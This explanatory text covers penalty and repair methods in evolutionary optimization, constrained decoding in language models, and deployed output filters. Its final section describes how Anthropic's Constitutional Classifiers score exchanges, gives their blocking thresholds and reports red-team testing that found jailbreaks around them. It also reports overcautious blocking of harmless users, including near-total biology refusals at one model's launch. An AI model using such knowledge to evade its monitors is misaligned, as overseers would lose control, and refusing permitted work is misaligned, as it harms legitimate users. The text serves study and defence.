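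Many penalty functions square the violation, which removes the sharp threshold. The score above 10 becomes x − λ(x − 10)², and its maximum is at x = 10 + 1/(2λ). With λ = 1, the best candidate is 10.5, and with λ = 5 it is 10.1. The best candidate gets closer to the limit as λ grows, but it still exceeds the limit for any finite λ.

A very large λ also causes problems. With λ = 1,000 and the unsquared penalty, x = 10.1 scores −89.9, far worse than x = 0. The search treats near misses as worthless, so in practice the penalty becomes a death penalty. Coello Coello describes the "minimum penalty rule", which is to set the penalty just above the level at which infeasible candidates would win. A higher penalty drives the population quickly into the interior of the feasible region and makes it hard to return to the edge, where the best solution often lies. A lower one makes the search waste time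 among infeasible candidates. The rule is hard to apply because in many problems nobody knows where the edge is until a simulator has checked a candidate.

Ishibuchi and colleagues found this trade-off on the knapsack problem when they tried eleven penalty strengths from 1.0 to 3.0. Stronger penalties left the solutions further from the best trade-offs, weaker ones reduced the variety of solutions, and no setting did as well as Baldwinian repair.

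**Static penalties** use the same coefficients throughout the run. One method from 1994 divides the violation of each constraint into levels and gives each level its own coefficient. As Michalewicz notes, five constraints with four levels each require 45 parameters, and the results depend heavily on them.

**Dynamic penalties** increase over time, so that the search can explore early and must satisfy the constraints later. In a schedule by Joines and Houck, the penalty multiplier at generation t is (C × t) raised to a chosen power. With C = 0.5 and a power of 2, it is 25 at generation 10 and 2,500 at generation 100. The method needs only a few parameters, but in the experiments that Michalewicz reports, the population sometimes settled early on an infeasible candidate, or on a feasible one far from the best. Increasing the penalty later may not move a population that has already converged.

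**Adaptive penalties** use feedback from the search. A simple version raises λ when too few candidates are feasible and lowers it when nearly all are. In *A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms*, Rahimi, Gandomi and colleagues (2022) object that adaptive penalties replace one parameter with others, such as how many generations of feedback to use before changing the penalty.

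According to an influential set of guidelines from 1989, reported by Coello Coello, penalties based on a candidate's distance from feasibility work better than penalties based on the number of constraints it breaks. If the only constraint on a beam is a minimum thickness, a count gives the same penalty to a beam that is a millimetre too thin and to one that is paper-thin, so it doesn't guide the search towards feasible designs. In one later experiment with a count-based penalty, the first generation contained no feasible candidates, and the researcher had to run a second evolutionary algorithm to produce a usable starting population.

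### Ranking candidates without choosing λ

Selection only requires knowing which of two candidates is better, so an algorithm can compare them without combining quality and constraint violation into one score. The engineer Kalyanmoy Deb proposed three rules for this in 2000. A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one. Between two feasible candidates, the one with the better objective wins, and between two infeasible candidates, the one with the smaller violation wins. If x must be at most 10 and the candidates are 9, 10.1 and 15, the rules rank them in that order. The rules never trade quality against violation, so the two can be in different units. With several constraints, however, the designer still has to put their violations on a common scale before adding them up.

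A drawback of Deb's rules is that an excellent candidate with a tiny violation ranks below every feasible one, however poor. Michalewicz found that an earlier method based on the same principle often got stuck on an infeasible candidate when the feasible region was small. The rules compare infeasible candidates without using the objective, so the population can cluster wherever the violation is easiest to reduce. Rahimi and colleagues list loss of diversity as the main weakness of Deb's approach and note that it sometimes needs higher mutation rates to compensate.

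Stochastic ranking, which Thomas Runarsson and Xin Yao also introduced in 2000, relaxes the rules at random. The algorithm sorts the population by repeatedly comparing neighbours and swapping those in the wrong order. If both neighbours are feasible, it compares them by objective. Otherwise, it compares them by objective with a fixed probability, usually a little under one half, and by violation the rest of the time. A candidate at 10.1 can therefore sometimes outrank one at 9. The method still has a parameter, but it replaces λ with a probability, which doesn't depend on the units of the objective.

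### Why infeasible candidates can be worth keeping

The best solution to a constrained problem often lies at the limit of what the constraints allow. The lightest safe beam, for example, can only just carry its load, and a slightly thinner beam is infeasible but closer to this optimum than most feasible beams. A population with candidates on both sides of the limit can approach it from two directions. For this reason, Rahimi and colleagues recommend keeping some infeasible candidates and describe an algorithm that retains a proportion of them in every generation.

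Infeasible candidates can also contain good parts. A beam with an excellent cross-section and a bad length fails the check, but crossover can pass the cross-section on to a child with a better length. The 1989 guidelines argued on these grounds that infeasible solutions "should provide information and not just be thrown away", in a passage that Michalewicz quotes. The Baldwinian knapsack populations, for example, consisted entirely of infeasible candidates and still led to better solutions than the feasible ones did.

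Keeping infeasible candidates only works if the algorithm can score them sensibly and if keeping them does no damage. Kononova and colleagues point out that in most real applications a candidate outside the permitted ranges has no meaningful score, because it describes something physically impossible. A beam that is too thin harms nobody in a computer simulation, and the engineer never has to build it. Keeping dangerous candidates would be much harder to defend if every candidate had to be tested physically.

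### How repair at the boundary biases a search

Even the simplest repairs can affect where a search ends up. Suppose a variable must stay between 0 and 1, the parent's value is 0.7, and a mutation moves it to 1.2. Clipping, which the literature calls saturation, sets it to 1. Mirroring reflects it to 0.8. Toroidal repair treats the range as a loop, so the value wraps around to 0.2. Other methods choose a random value, or the point halfway between the parent and the bound, which is 0.85.

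Padhye, Mittal and Deb (2015), in *Feasibility Preserving Constraint-Handling Strategies for Real Parameter Evolutionary Optimization*, showed that the success of clipping can depend on whether the solution lies on the boundary. They used particle swarm optimization, in which candidates are pulled towards the best points found so far. One of their test problems has 20 variables, and the best value of each is 0. When the permitted range was 0 to 10, which put the solution on the boundary, 44 of 50 runs with clipping found it, typically after about 1,300 evaluations. When they widened the range to −1 to 10, none of the 50 runs succeeded within a million evaluations. Their own repair method, which picks a random point along the line back into the feasible region and favours points near the boundary, succeeded in every run in both cases. It took about 47,000 evaluations in the first case, where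 clipping was faster only because it moved candidates onto the boundary that contained the solution.

This experiment measures performance on a particular problem. To isolate the algorithm's own bias, Caraffini and colleagues used an objective that returns a new random number between 0 and 1 for every evaluation, regardless of the candidate. No region is better than any other, so the final answers from many runs should spread evenly across the search space. If they cluster, the algorithm has a structural bias, which is a preference for some regions independent of the objective.

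They tested differential evolution, which creates a mutant by adding the difference between two candidates to a third:

mutant = x₁ + F × (x₂ − x₃),

where F controls the step size. The algorithm mixes the mutant with an existing candidate and keeps the child if it is at least as good as that candidate. Caraffini and colleagues combined four mutation formulas with two kinds of crossover, three ways of handling violations (clipping, toroidal repair and a penalty) and three population sizes (5, 20 and 100). This made 72 set-ups. They ran each one 50 times in 30 dimensions, with 300,000 evaluations per run.

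Only one of the eight combinations of mutation and crossover, DE/current-to-best/1/bin, showed a clear bias. Its mutation formula pulls each candidate towards the best one found so far. Its final answers clustered near the centre of the search space under both repairs and at all three population sizes, but not with the penalty. The penalty worked like rejection here because it gave every infeasible child a score of 2 in a minimization problem where no feasible candidate could score above 1, so an infeasible child never replaced its parent.

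The result shows that repair can contribute to a bias, but it is weaker evidence that the other seven combinations have none. Caraffini and colleagues judged the clustering by eye. They had also chosen small values for F and the crossover rate to keep candidates inside the boundaries as much as possible, so repairs were needed less often than in many practical runs. Kononova and colleagues cite more recent studies in which the effect on structural bias varied with the method of handling violations. A penalty does not always prevent this bias, since a genetic algorithm that used one still showed visible clustering in the 2019 study.

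Researchers now rely less on visual inspection to detect structural bias. *Structural bias in multi-objective optimisation* (2026) describes a toolbox that applies 39 statistical tests to the final answers and combines the results with a classifier. It also describes a successor that replaces most of the testing with a neural network. *Explainable Benchmarking for Iterative Optimization Heuristics* (2024) used both approaches on the best-performing configurations of two families of algorithms. Those based on differential evolution often had a bias towards the boundaries, while those based on CMA-ES, a method that adjusts the shape of the region it samples from, almost always favoured the centre. Most solutions in the benchmark used for the comparison lie away from the boundaries, which might partly explain why CMA-ES does so well on it.

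Kononova and colleagues also measured how the repairs affect a search in progress, again with a random objective. Toroidal repair changed the direction of the search most, while clipping and the halfway method changed it least. Clipping also made the population spread out increasingly over the run, whereas random replacement and the halfway method made it contract. Padhye and colleagues had warned instead that clipping reduces diversity. The findings probably differ because the conditions were different. With a random objective, clipped values pile up at both ends of the range, which counts as a wide spread even though many of the values are identical. With a real objective that favours one end, they pile up at that end and the population loses its variety.

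These effects matter most when repairs are frequent. In one study that Kononova and colleagues cite, successful versions of differential evolution produced up to 93% infeasible candidates on the harder problems. At that rate, the repair rule may influence the search as much as the algorithm does. Yet Kononova and colleagues found that 15 of the 27 recent papers they reviewed on new versions of differential evolution neither named a repair method nor released code that would reveal it. For seven of those 15, a reader could guess that the method came from the older algorithm on which the new one was based.

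### Language models as mutation operators

Some evolutionary systems now produce variation by giving a language model a parent program and asking for a modified version, instead of changing the code at random. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes such a system for programs in a small special-purpose language. A checker tests whether each new program has valid syntax, uses only permitted building blocks and combines data types correctly.

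If a program fails, the system sends it back to the model with the reason for the failure and asks again, up to five times. If the model still hasn't produced a valid program, a second model gets the same number of attempts. The run ends if both fail, which never happened in the experiments.

This combines rejection with repair. Like the death penalty, it keeps every invalid program out of the population. But because the model is given both the failed program and the error, its next attempt may be a corrected version of the last one instead of a fresh draw. The system then writes that corrected version into the population, as in Lamarckian repair. Any bias in how the model fixes errors could therefore shape the search, much as a clipping rule does. For example, if the model tends to resolve type errors with the same few simple expressions, those expressions would become more common with each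 generation.

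## Constrained decoding in language models

Constrained decoding checks a language model's output while the model is still writing it, whereas the program-writing system described above checks a program only after the model has finished. Before each token, software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output and masks the rest. Developers use this mainly for formats with an exact grammar, such as program code, SQL (a language for database queries) and JSON (a common format for passing data between programs). A single misplaced bracket in any of these can break the software that reads the output.

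### How masking works

The simplest way to enforce a grammar is whole-output rejection, in which a parser checks each finished text and the model starts again if it fails. For the SQLite test files mentioned earlier, this took about 250 attempts per valid file. Much of that work was wasted because the model finishes every file, even one that broke the grammar beyond repair at its tenth token.

Masking avoids this waste by repeating a short procedure for every token. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with the expression (bvand s t), which combines two binary numbers. Suppose the model has written "(bv". The software keeps two records of this text. The parser state is the position in the grammar, where the next item must be the name of an operation. The lexer state covers the unfinished word "bv", which could still become bvand, bvlshr or bvor.

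The software then compares these states with the model's vocabulary. Tokens that begin with "a", "l" or "o" may be allowed, while "x" is not. The token that ends the output is allowed only when the text is already complete. Next, the software sets the forbidden probabilities to zero and rescales the others:

q(v | prefix) = p(v | prefix) / (the sum of p over all allowed tokens).

If the model gave "a" a probability of 0.2, "l" 0.1, "o" 0.1 and the forbidden tokens 0.6 in total, the allowed tokens' new probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The system draws a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and updates both states.

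Any output that finishes under the mask is grammatical, but the system may hit its length limit partway through a valid expression. To prevent this, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, suggest masking tokens that would leave too little room to finish the expression.

### How masking distorts the probabilities

Suppose a model starts its output with a or b, each with probability 0.5. If it then writes freely, the output is valid with probability 0.9 after a and 0.1 after b. On average, 100 free drafts include 45 valid ones that start with a and 5 that start with b. Rejection keeps only the valid drafts, so a starts 90% of its outputs, which matches exact conditioning on validity. With masking, a starts only 50% of outputs. The mask doesn't change the first token's probabilities because both tokens can lead to a valid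 ending, and later masks force every output that starts with b into one of its few valid endings.

The 45 drafts that would have started with b and failed instead become valid outputs that start with b, as if a repair rule had kept their beginnings and rewritten their endings.

The missing term is the probability that a prefix will end validly. Call it h(prefix), where the model writes freely from that prefix onwards. The exact probability of the next token v is

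p(v | prefix) × h(prefix + v) / h(prefix).

For a, this is 0.5 × 0.9/0.5, or 0.9. A mask only distinguishes tokens that can lead to a valid ending from tokens that can't, so it treats h = 0.9 and h = 0.1 alike. Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that masking gives the exact probabilities at a step only if h is the same for every allowed token. They also prove that the KL divergence of the masked probabilities from the exact ones at a single step is at most the logarithm of the ratio of the largest h to the smallest. Here the ratio is 9, so the limit is 2.2 nats, and the actual divergence is 0.51 nats.

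Exact conditioning divides the probability of every valid output by the same number, p(safe). Masking divides it by the product, over all steps, of the total probability the model gave to allowed tokens. If all the failures in the example happen at one later step, masking makes valid outputs that start with b ten times as likely as before, and those that start with a only 1.1 times as likely. Masking therefore raises an output's probability most when the model gave little probability to the allowed tokens.

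The distortion can be large even when the model gives every string the same probability. In an example that Özgü and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a model writes five random binary digits, and the grammar accepts 00000 and every string that starts with 1. Each of these 17 valid strings should have a probability of 1/17, or about 6%. Under masking, 00000 has a probability of one half, because the first digit is 0 half the time and 00000 is the only valid string that starts with 0.

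The difference between the masked answer and the exact answer doesn't matter for many uses. If a program needs one valid JSON record and the model assigns nearly all the probability to one version, the two answers will usually be the same. The difference matters more when a developer needs many varied samples, or when the model's most probable opening leads to text the grammar forbids.

### Learning from dead ends

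Computing h exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of every valid continuation, and there are far too many. Several methods estimate it instead.

ASAp, short for adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures, is a 2024 method by Kanghee Park and colleagues. It first assumes that every allowed prefix will end validly, so it draws its first sample the same way plain masking does. Each sample reveals some continuations that break the grammar, and the algorithm subtracts their probability from its estimates of h. In the example, suppose b can fail in two ways, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, and a can fail in one way, with probability 0.1. If ASAp finds the 0.6 failure first, its estimate for b falls to 0.4, and b's share of first tokens falls from 50% to 29%. Once it has found all three failures, b's share is the correct 10%. But if it finds a's failure first, b's share rises to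 53%, which is worse than plain masking.

This happened when Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues used ASAp to write SQLite test files. The first 100 samples were further from the conditional distribution than masked samples were, and they report that ASAp can take thousands of samples to start converging. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp can converge slowly because it has to discover each error separately, and the number of possible errors can grow exponentially with the length of the output. ASAp works well if a few errors account for most of the failures.

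*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes a related method that still rejects whole outputs, but records invalid prefixes and stops the model from generating them again. It discards fewer drafts as this record grows.

### Correcting a finished sample

The sampler that Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues proposed in 2025 uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) instead of estimating h. MCMC is a family of methods that reach a target distribution through a series of small random changes. The sampler generates a complete output under the mask, then picks a point in that output, keeps everything before it, and generates a new ending under the mask. It either moves to the new version or keeps the old one, then repeats the process from a newly picked point.

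The decision depends on how probable each version is under the unmasked model and how easily the mask produces it. In the simplest variant, which rewrites the whole output every time, the sampler accepts the new version with probability

min(1, [p(new) × m(old)] / [p(old) × m(new)]),

where p is the unmasked probability and m the masked one. The total p(safe) cancels out of this ratio, so nobody has to compute it.

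Suppose a and b each have a single valid ending. The two outputs have unmasked probabilities of 0.45 and 0.05, and masked probabilities of 0.5 each. The sampler always accepts a move from b to a, but accepts a move from a to b only one time in nine. The share of b starts at 50%, as under masking, then falls to 28% after one step, 18% after two and 11% after five, approaching 10%. The output is valid at every step, so a user can stop early to save time if they accept less accuracy.

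Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues compared three variants against masking and ASAp, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 36 problems that involved writing short formulas or parsing English sentences. After ten steps, the variant that always restarted from scratch had reduced the measured KL divergence about fivefold relative to masking and almost ninefold relative to ten steps of ASAp. The other two variants, which rewrote only part of the output, reduced it by a factor of 2.1 to 2.4 relative to masking.

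They also tested whether this helps with fuzzing, which finds bugs by running a program on many automatically varied inputs and works better with good starting examples. They generated 100 starting files with each method and ran a fuzzer five times for an hour each. The fuzzer reached 28.3% of the branches in SQLite's code with masked files, 29.9% with ASAp and 33.7% with the best MCMC variant. On a library that reads XML files, the figures were 10.7%, 11.1% and 12.8%.

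When the three MCMC variants were used for fuzzing, their ranking by code coverage was roughly the reverse of their ranking by closeness to the conditional distribution. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the fuzzer benefits from variations on the same file, which the variant with the highest coverage produces because it tends to rewrite the parts where the model was uncertain. All three variants beat masking in this test.

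The main drawback of MCMC is time, since ten steps can take up to eleven generations for one output. With only two steps, the fuzzing results were about the same as with masking. *TreeCoder* (Princis et al., 2025) compares MCMC with sequential Monte Carlo, which writes a group of partial outputs side by side and periodically replaces weak ones with copies of strong ones. Sequential Monte Carlo suits graphics processors, which do many calculations in parallel, but needs more memory.

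### Predicting validity from the parser

Özgü and colleagues try to do the work of estimating h once, before anyone uses the system. Their method, SHIM, trains a small model that uses the parser state, the lexer state and the candidate next token to predict whether an output will end validly. The masking software already computes both states, so using them adds almost no computation.

To train the predictor for a grammar, the language model writes 1,000 outputs without a mask. The software replays each one through the parser and records the two states at every token. It labels every token in an output "valid" if the finished output parsed and "invalid" if it didn't. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then learns to predict the label. During decoding, the system multiplies each allowed token's probability by the prediction and rescales. In the example, good predictions of 0.9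 for a and 0.1 for b would restore the 90% share immediately. Forbidden tokens stay at zero, so a bad prediction can distort the probabilities but can't make an output ungrammatical.

The predictor is approximate because two prefixes with the same parser state may have different chances of leading to a valid output. For example, a model that has written a sensible first argument may be more likely to close the bracket than one that has written nonsense.

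Özgü and colleagues tested SHIM with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 14 grammars for operations on binary numbers. The KL divergence from the exact distribution averaged 0.16 with masking, 0.35 with ASAp and 0.04 with the logistic regression, though masking did better on two of the grammars. Generating an output took 2.5 seconds with SHIM, 3.0 with masking and 16.6 with ASAp. SHIM was probably faster than masking because it avoided openings that force a long, awkward ending.

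SHIM beat masking on three of four database queries. It lost on the only query that joined two tables, where the model must track which table each column belongs to. With the full SQL grammar, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one sample.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages ASAp. Özgü and colleagues gave it at most 100 samples per grammar because more would have taken too long, and Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues compared it at ten steps and 100 samples. These experiments show that ASAp is impractical on small sampling budgets, but they don't show that it converges to the wrong distribution. SHIM needs a new set of training samples for each grammar and each language model, and each set must contain enough successes. On a task like the SQLite test files, where 0.4% of free outputs were valid, 1,000 samples would include about four valid ones.

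### Masking and redrawing compared on brick models

The methods so far use a grammar that stays the same throughout the output. *BriConstrain* (Magar, Hertz and colleagues, 2026) uses masking to enforce a rule that depends on everything the model has already written. Its language models design LEGO structures from a text description, one part at a time, and no two parts may occupy the same space. Whether a part fits depends on all the parts before it, so no grammar written in advance can express the rule.

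For each brick, the model first chooses its type and which earlier brick to attach it to. The software looks up the ways those two types of brick can join, tries each one in the current build and discards any that cause a collision. It then converts the remaining options into token sequences and masks any token that doesn't continue one of them.

Magar and colleagues compared this with rejecting single parts, where the model redraws a colliding part until the part fits or the model has made eight attempts. They used BrickNet, an existing 14-billion-parameter model, and their own model, ICLF, which writes positions as plain coordinates. Each method produced four builds per description, for a total of 2,048 builds with BrickNet and 1,708 with ICLF.

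| Model and method | Collision-free builds | Collision-free, second checker | Match to description | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrickNet, unconstrained | 30.9% | 25.7% | 0.264 | 1.00 |
| BrickNet, up to eight attempts per part | 74.3% | 50.8% | 0.254 | 2.14 |
| BrickNet, masking | 90.8% | 64.1% | 0.257 | 1.26 |
| ICLF, unconstrained | 14.6% | 16.7% | 0.296 | 1.00 |
| ICLF, up to eight attempts per part | 32.8% | 29.7% | 0.340 | 2.47 |
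| ICLF, masking | 65.2% | 58.7% | 0.262 | 1.56 |

Masking produced more valid builds than redrawing on both models and took about 60% as long. The second checker, which the software did not use during decoding, has a different collision test. Masking also scored highest on this checker, but its lead over unconstrained BrickNet was much smaller, so part of the 90.8% probably reflects placements that narrowly pass one checker and fail the other.

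Most of masking's advantage on BrickNet came from looking one decision ahead. The first version constrained only how a part attached, and 47.4% of its builds were collision-free, slightly fewer than with two attempts per part. In 99.9% of the remaining invalid parts, the model had chosen a parent with no free place for the new brick, and the software then let it write any placement in the correct format. The full method also masks parents that have no room. This is a crude version of the missing term h, since it identifies choices that are certain to fail but not those that are only likely to.

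On ICLF, the gain in validity came with a drop in the score for how well pictures of the build match the description, from 0.296 to 0.262, while redrawing raised the score to 0.340. Nearly all of the drop appeared when Magar and colleagues added the rule about parents; without that rule, the score was 0.292. Possibly the model could place the brick sensibly only in relation to the parent it preferred, and the mask moved the brick to a valid position that didn't suit the design. Visual similarity to a human-made reference build barely changed.

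Magar and colleagues also tried a soft version, which subtracts β from the score of each masked token before the model's scores are converted to probabilities. This multiplies the token's probability by exp(−β) before rescaling, like the penalty formula with λ = β, but at each step rather than for the whole output. They wanted the model to be able to choose a token the software had masked if it scored that token highly enough, because the table of possible attachments covers only about 96% of those in real builds.

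Replacing the hard mask with a penalty did not help much. With ICLF, 24.4% of parts were invalid at β = 8, the strongest penalty tested, compared with 12.1% under the equivalent hard mask. The description score was slightly higher with the penalty, at 0.309 compared with 0.292. With BrickNet, the penalty brought almost no visual benefit, and about 70% of the placements made despite the penalty collided.

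The penalty fails because the model often assigns high probability to wrong tokens. Where BrickNet overrode the model's choice, the model had typically put more than 99% of its probability on masked tokens. If that share is 99.99%, a penalty of β = 8 still leaves a 77% chance of drawing a masked token. A large enough penalty would stop this, but it would also block the valid placements missing from the table, which the penalty was meant to allow.

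### Training a model under the mask

The corrections above leave the language model unchanged. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the model so that its first choices work well with the mask.

One of their tasks is to turn English sentences into glosses, the written labels for signs in a sign language. The grammar allows only glosses from a fixed list. In one test sentence, the untrained model's most likely first token was THE, with a probability of 0.82. The list had no suitable gloss that began with THE, so the mask forced the model to complete it as THEREFORE-DESC, using tokens that had almost no probability. As with b in the earlier example, a likely first token led to a poor output.

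Beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial outputs at each step, avoided that trap but replaced three of the sentence's content words with a generic gloss, X. The result was almost as probable under the model as the correct answer, so a better search for probable outputs doesn't solve the problem.

GrammarRL needs no correct answers to train on. For each input, the model being trained generates three outputs under the mask, and beam search adds a fourth. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each output in two ways. The direct reward is the average log-probability of the output given the input. The reverse reward is the average log-probability of the input given the output, and it is low when the output has lost information, as with the three Xs. The algorithm combines the two rewards, compares each output's total with the average of the other three, and makes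 the better outputs more likely. It also uses a penalty to discourage drift from the original model.

The mask applies when the model generates the outputs but not when the frozen copy scores them. After masking, a forced token can have a probability of 1 because no other token is allowed, so a masked score would make the end of THEREFORE-DESC look natural. The unmasked score shows how improbable it was.

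Across three tasks and three sizes of Llama model, training raised the scores of masked decoding by an average of 9.8 points out of 100, without adding computation when the model is in use. For the smallest model, the score for glosses rose from 34 to 57. The method did less well at finding names in news text, where the largest model improved from 75 to 79, while beam search on the untrained model scored 86. Tuccio and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so the results don't show how much scores vary between training runs.

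The model learns to avoid openings that lead to valid but bad outputs. It gets no examples of invalid outputs with low rewards, because the mask removes them before scoring. Training probably still makes valid outputs more likely without a mask, since the updates act on the unmasked probabilities. But all the tests kept the mask on, so it is unclear how well the model would follow the grammar without it. The model also doesn't learn the conditional distribution, because training favours outputs with high rewards instead of preserving the original proportions.

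A model trained with a grammar can also learn shortcuts that the grammar permits. When Tuccio and colleagues trained the smallest model on the direct reward alone, it left empty 24% of the fields that should have contained a name, up from 9% before training. An empty field is always valid under the grammar and usually probable. With the reverse reward alone, another trap gloss, THERE-DESC, appeared about 140 times in 2,000 test sentences, compared with 33 under the direct reward and 67 under an equal mix. Changing the grammar also requires retraining the model.

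### Why rules about meaning rarely become masks

A mask needs a procedure that lists, for any unfinished text, the tokens that still allow a valid ending. A parser provides this for a grammar, and the collision checker for bricks. Zhang and colleagues extend this approach to names that change between situations. Their system builds part of the grammar while the model writes, so that a database query can only use columns that exist in that database. In their SQL tests with a small model, the share of queries that returned the right result rose from 76% to 100%. The system generated text 11% to 18% more slowly than a standard masking tool.

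An online shop could treat phone numbers the same way. Wherever a number starts, the mask would allow only numbers from a checked list of businesses. This would have kept Fernando's number out of the reply, but it would not ensure that the number given belonged to the right pharmacy. Zhang and colleagues describe the same limit. A mask can enforce that a name is on the list, has the right type and was declared earlier in the program. Whether the output means the right thing is in general undecidable, which means that no algorithm can settle it in every case, so rules about meaning need a separate checker.

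"No instructions for a weapon" is a rule of this kind. Nobody can compile a list of dangerous meanings, and the same instructions can appear in countless wordings, languages and codes. Even a perfect judge of finished texts would not provide a useful mask, because a mask forbids a token only if no valid ending remains, and almost any unfinished sentence can still end harmlessly. For example, "To make the poison, you need" could continue "a licence and a laboratory". The mask would therefore allow the text until the harmful information was nearly complete.

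Developers can ban a list of words, as *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (2024) does to reduce offensive language. Its list breaks down into 871 tokens that might be part of a banned word, some of which are a problem only next to certain other tokens. The constraint reliably keeps the listed words out, but it checks spelling rather than meaning, so it can't stop an insult made of ordinary words and would also block a quotation from someone reporting abuse.

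Blocking a specific string can make things worse. Suppose a mask forbids Fernando's phone number. The model writes "call" and the first eight digits, which the mask allows because they could begin another number. At the ninth digit, the mask forbids the one that would complete Fernando's number, so the model picks another and gives the customer a different stranger's number. Rejection would have discarded the whole draft, and the next one might have sent the customer to the pharmacy's website.

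For rules about meaning, it makes more sense to estimate how likely the finished text is to break the rule and lower the probability of risky tokens accordingly. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) does this for toxic language with a small model that predicts how toxic the rest of the text will be. The maximum toxicity of outputs from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, fell from 0.254 to 0.015, with similar fluency and variety. Penalizing risky tokens makes toxic text rarer but doesn't rule it out, and the method can only be as good as the predictor. A simpler alternative is to leave the probabilities unchanged and run a classifier on the text as it is generated, stopping the reply if it becomes harmful.

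## Output filters in deployed systems

Companies that run chatbots often place a classifier between the model and the user. The classifier scores each prompt and its reply together for how likely they are to break a rule. If the score passes a threshold, the system either acts at once or first sends the exchange to a slower, more accurate checker. It can block the reply, redact part of it, generate another or send the prompt to a different model.

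Anthropic has published detailed figures for one such filter, Constitutional Classifiers, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### The first version of Constitutional Classifiers

For the first version, from 2025, Anthropic's researchers wrote a list of rules about allowed and forbidden content. They called this list a constitution, but it is separate from the one that sets out Claude's values. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. The researchers generated synthetic training data from the rules and trained two classifiers on it, one for prompts and one for replies.

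Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the filter cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. The filter also raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, although Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant. The main weakness was that the reply classifier had no access to the prompt, so it could miss a harmful reply whose meaning depended on the question.

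### One exchange through the 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that scores each reply together with its prompt. For example, if a student asked Claude how manufacturers grow a virus for a vaccine, it would score the question and Claude's answer together.

As Claude processes each token, its neural network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. Claude has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe requires almost no extra computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

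The name of a dangerous virus might raise the score for a token or two, so the system uses a running average, which stays low unless the score is high for a stretch of text.

The probe was harder to train than to run because each training label covers a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange can begin with harmless text. If two exchanges share an opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe's score for that opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful. The probe could then score the opening as harmless with little penalty, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange drew a large one.

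If the student's exchange passes the probe's threshold, the system sends it to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines both results:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Suppose the probe's score is 1, the classifier's is −3, and the system blocks anything above 0. The final score is 0.55 − 1.35, or −0.8, so the student gets the answer. Combining the two works well because their errors overlap less than those of two separate classifiers.

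### What the tests measured

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, starting with their own rebuild of the 2025 system. They paid outside testers, known as red-teamers, to look for ways around each one. They counted a way around a design as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

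| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

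Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the final design. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and no method got all eight answers at the required level of detail. Anthropic estimates that the filter would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The reduction in compute is large enough to be convincing, but the evidence that the final design is the most robust is weaker. If it had the same vulnerability rate as the design above it in the table, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time. There is better evidence that the newer designs improve on the old one. Together, the newer designs had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. However, the designs guarded different models, and the bounty rules and test questions changed along the way. Experts outside the bounty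 program also found universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, for the third design, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the rebuilt 2025 design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the drop probably came from better training and calibration rather than from the probe or the second stage.

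### Why most blocked exchanges are harmless

Suppose 10 in every million exchanges are harmful, and a filter has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. Per million exchanges, the filter blocks 9 of the 10 harmful ones and about 500 harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of the blocked exchanges are harmful, even though the filter classifies about 99.95% of all exchanges correctly.

Higher recall barely helps, since a filter that caught all 10 harmful exchanges would still block 500 harmless ones. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million, roughly 55 times lower. The share of correct blocks depends mostly on how rare harmful exchanges are. If 1,000 exchanges per million were harmful, the same filter would catch 900, and about 64% of its blocks would be correct.

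Whether 9 catches justify 500 blocks depends on the harm. They may when the harm is a biological weapon, but few people would accept that ratio for mild profanity.

The false positives also fall on particular users, such as virologists, who may see them every day. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and didn't want to delay the model for everyone else (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In August it rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more benign uses and retrained the classifier. This reduced biology-related interventions by about 85% in the company's tests.

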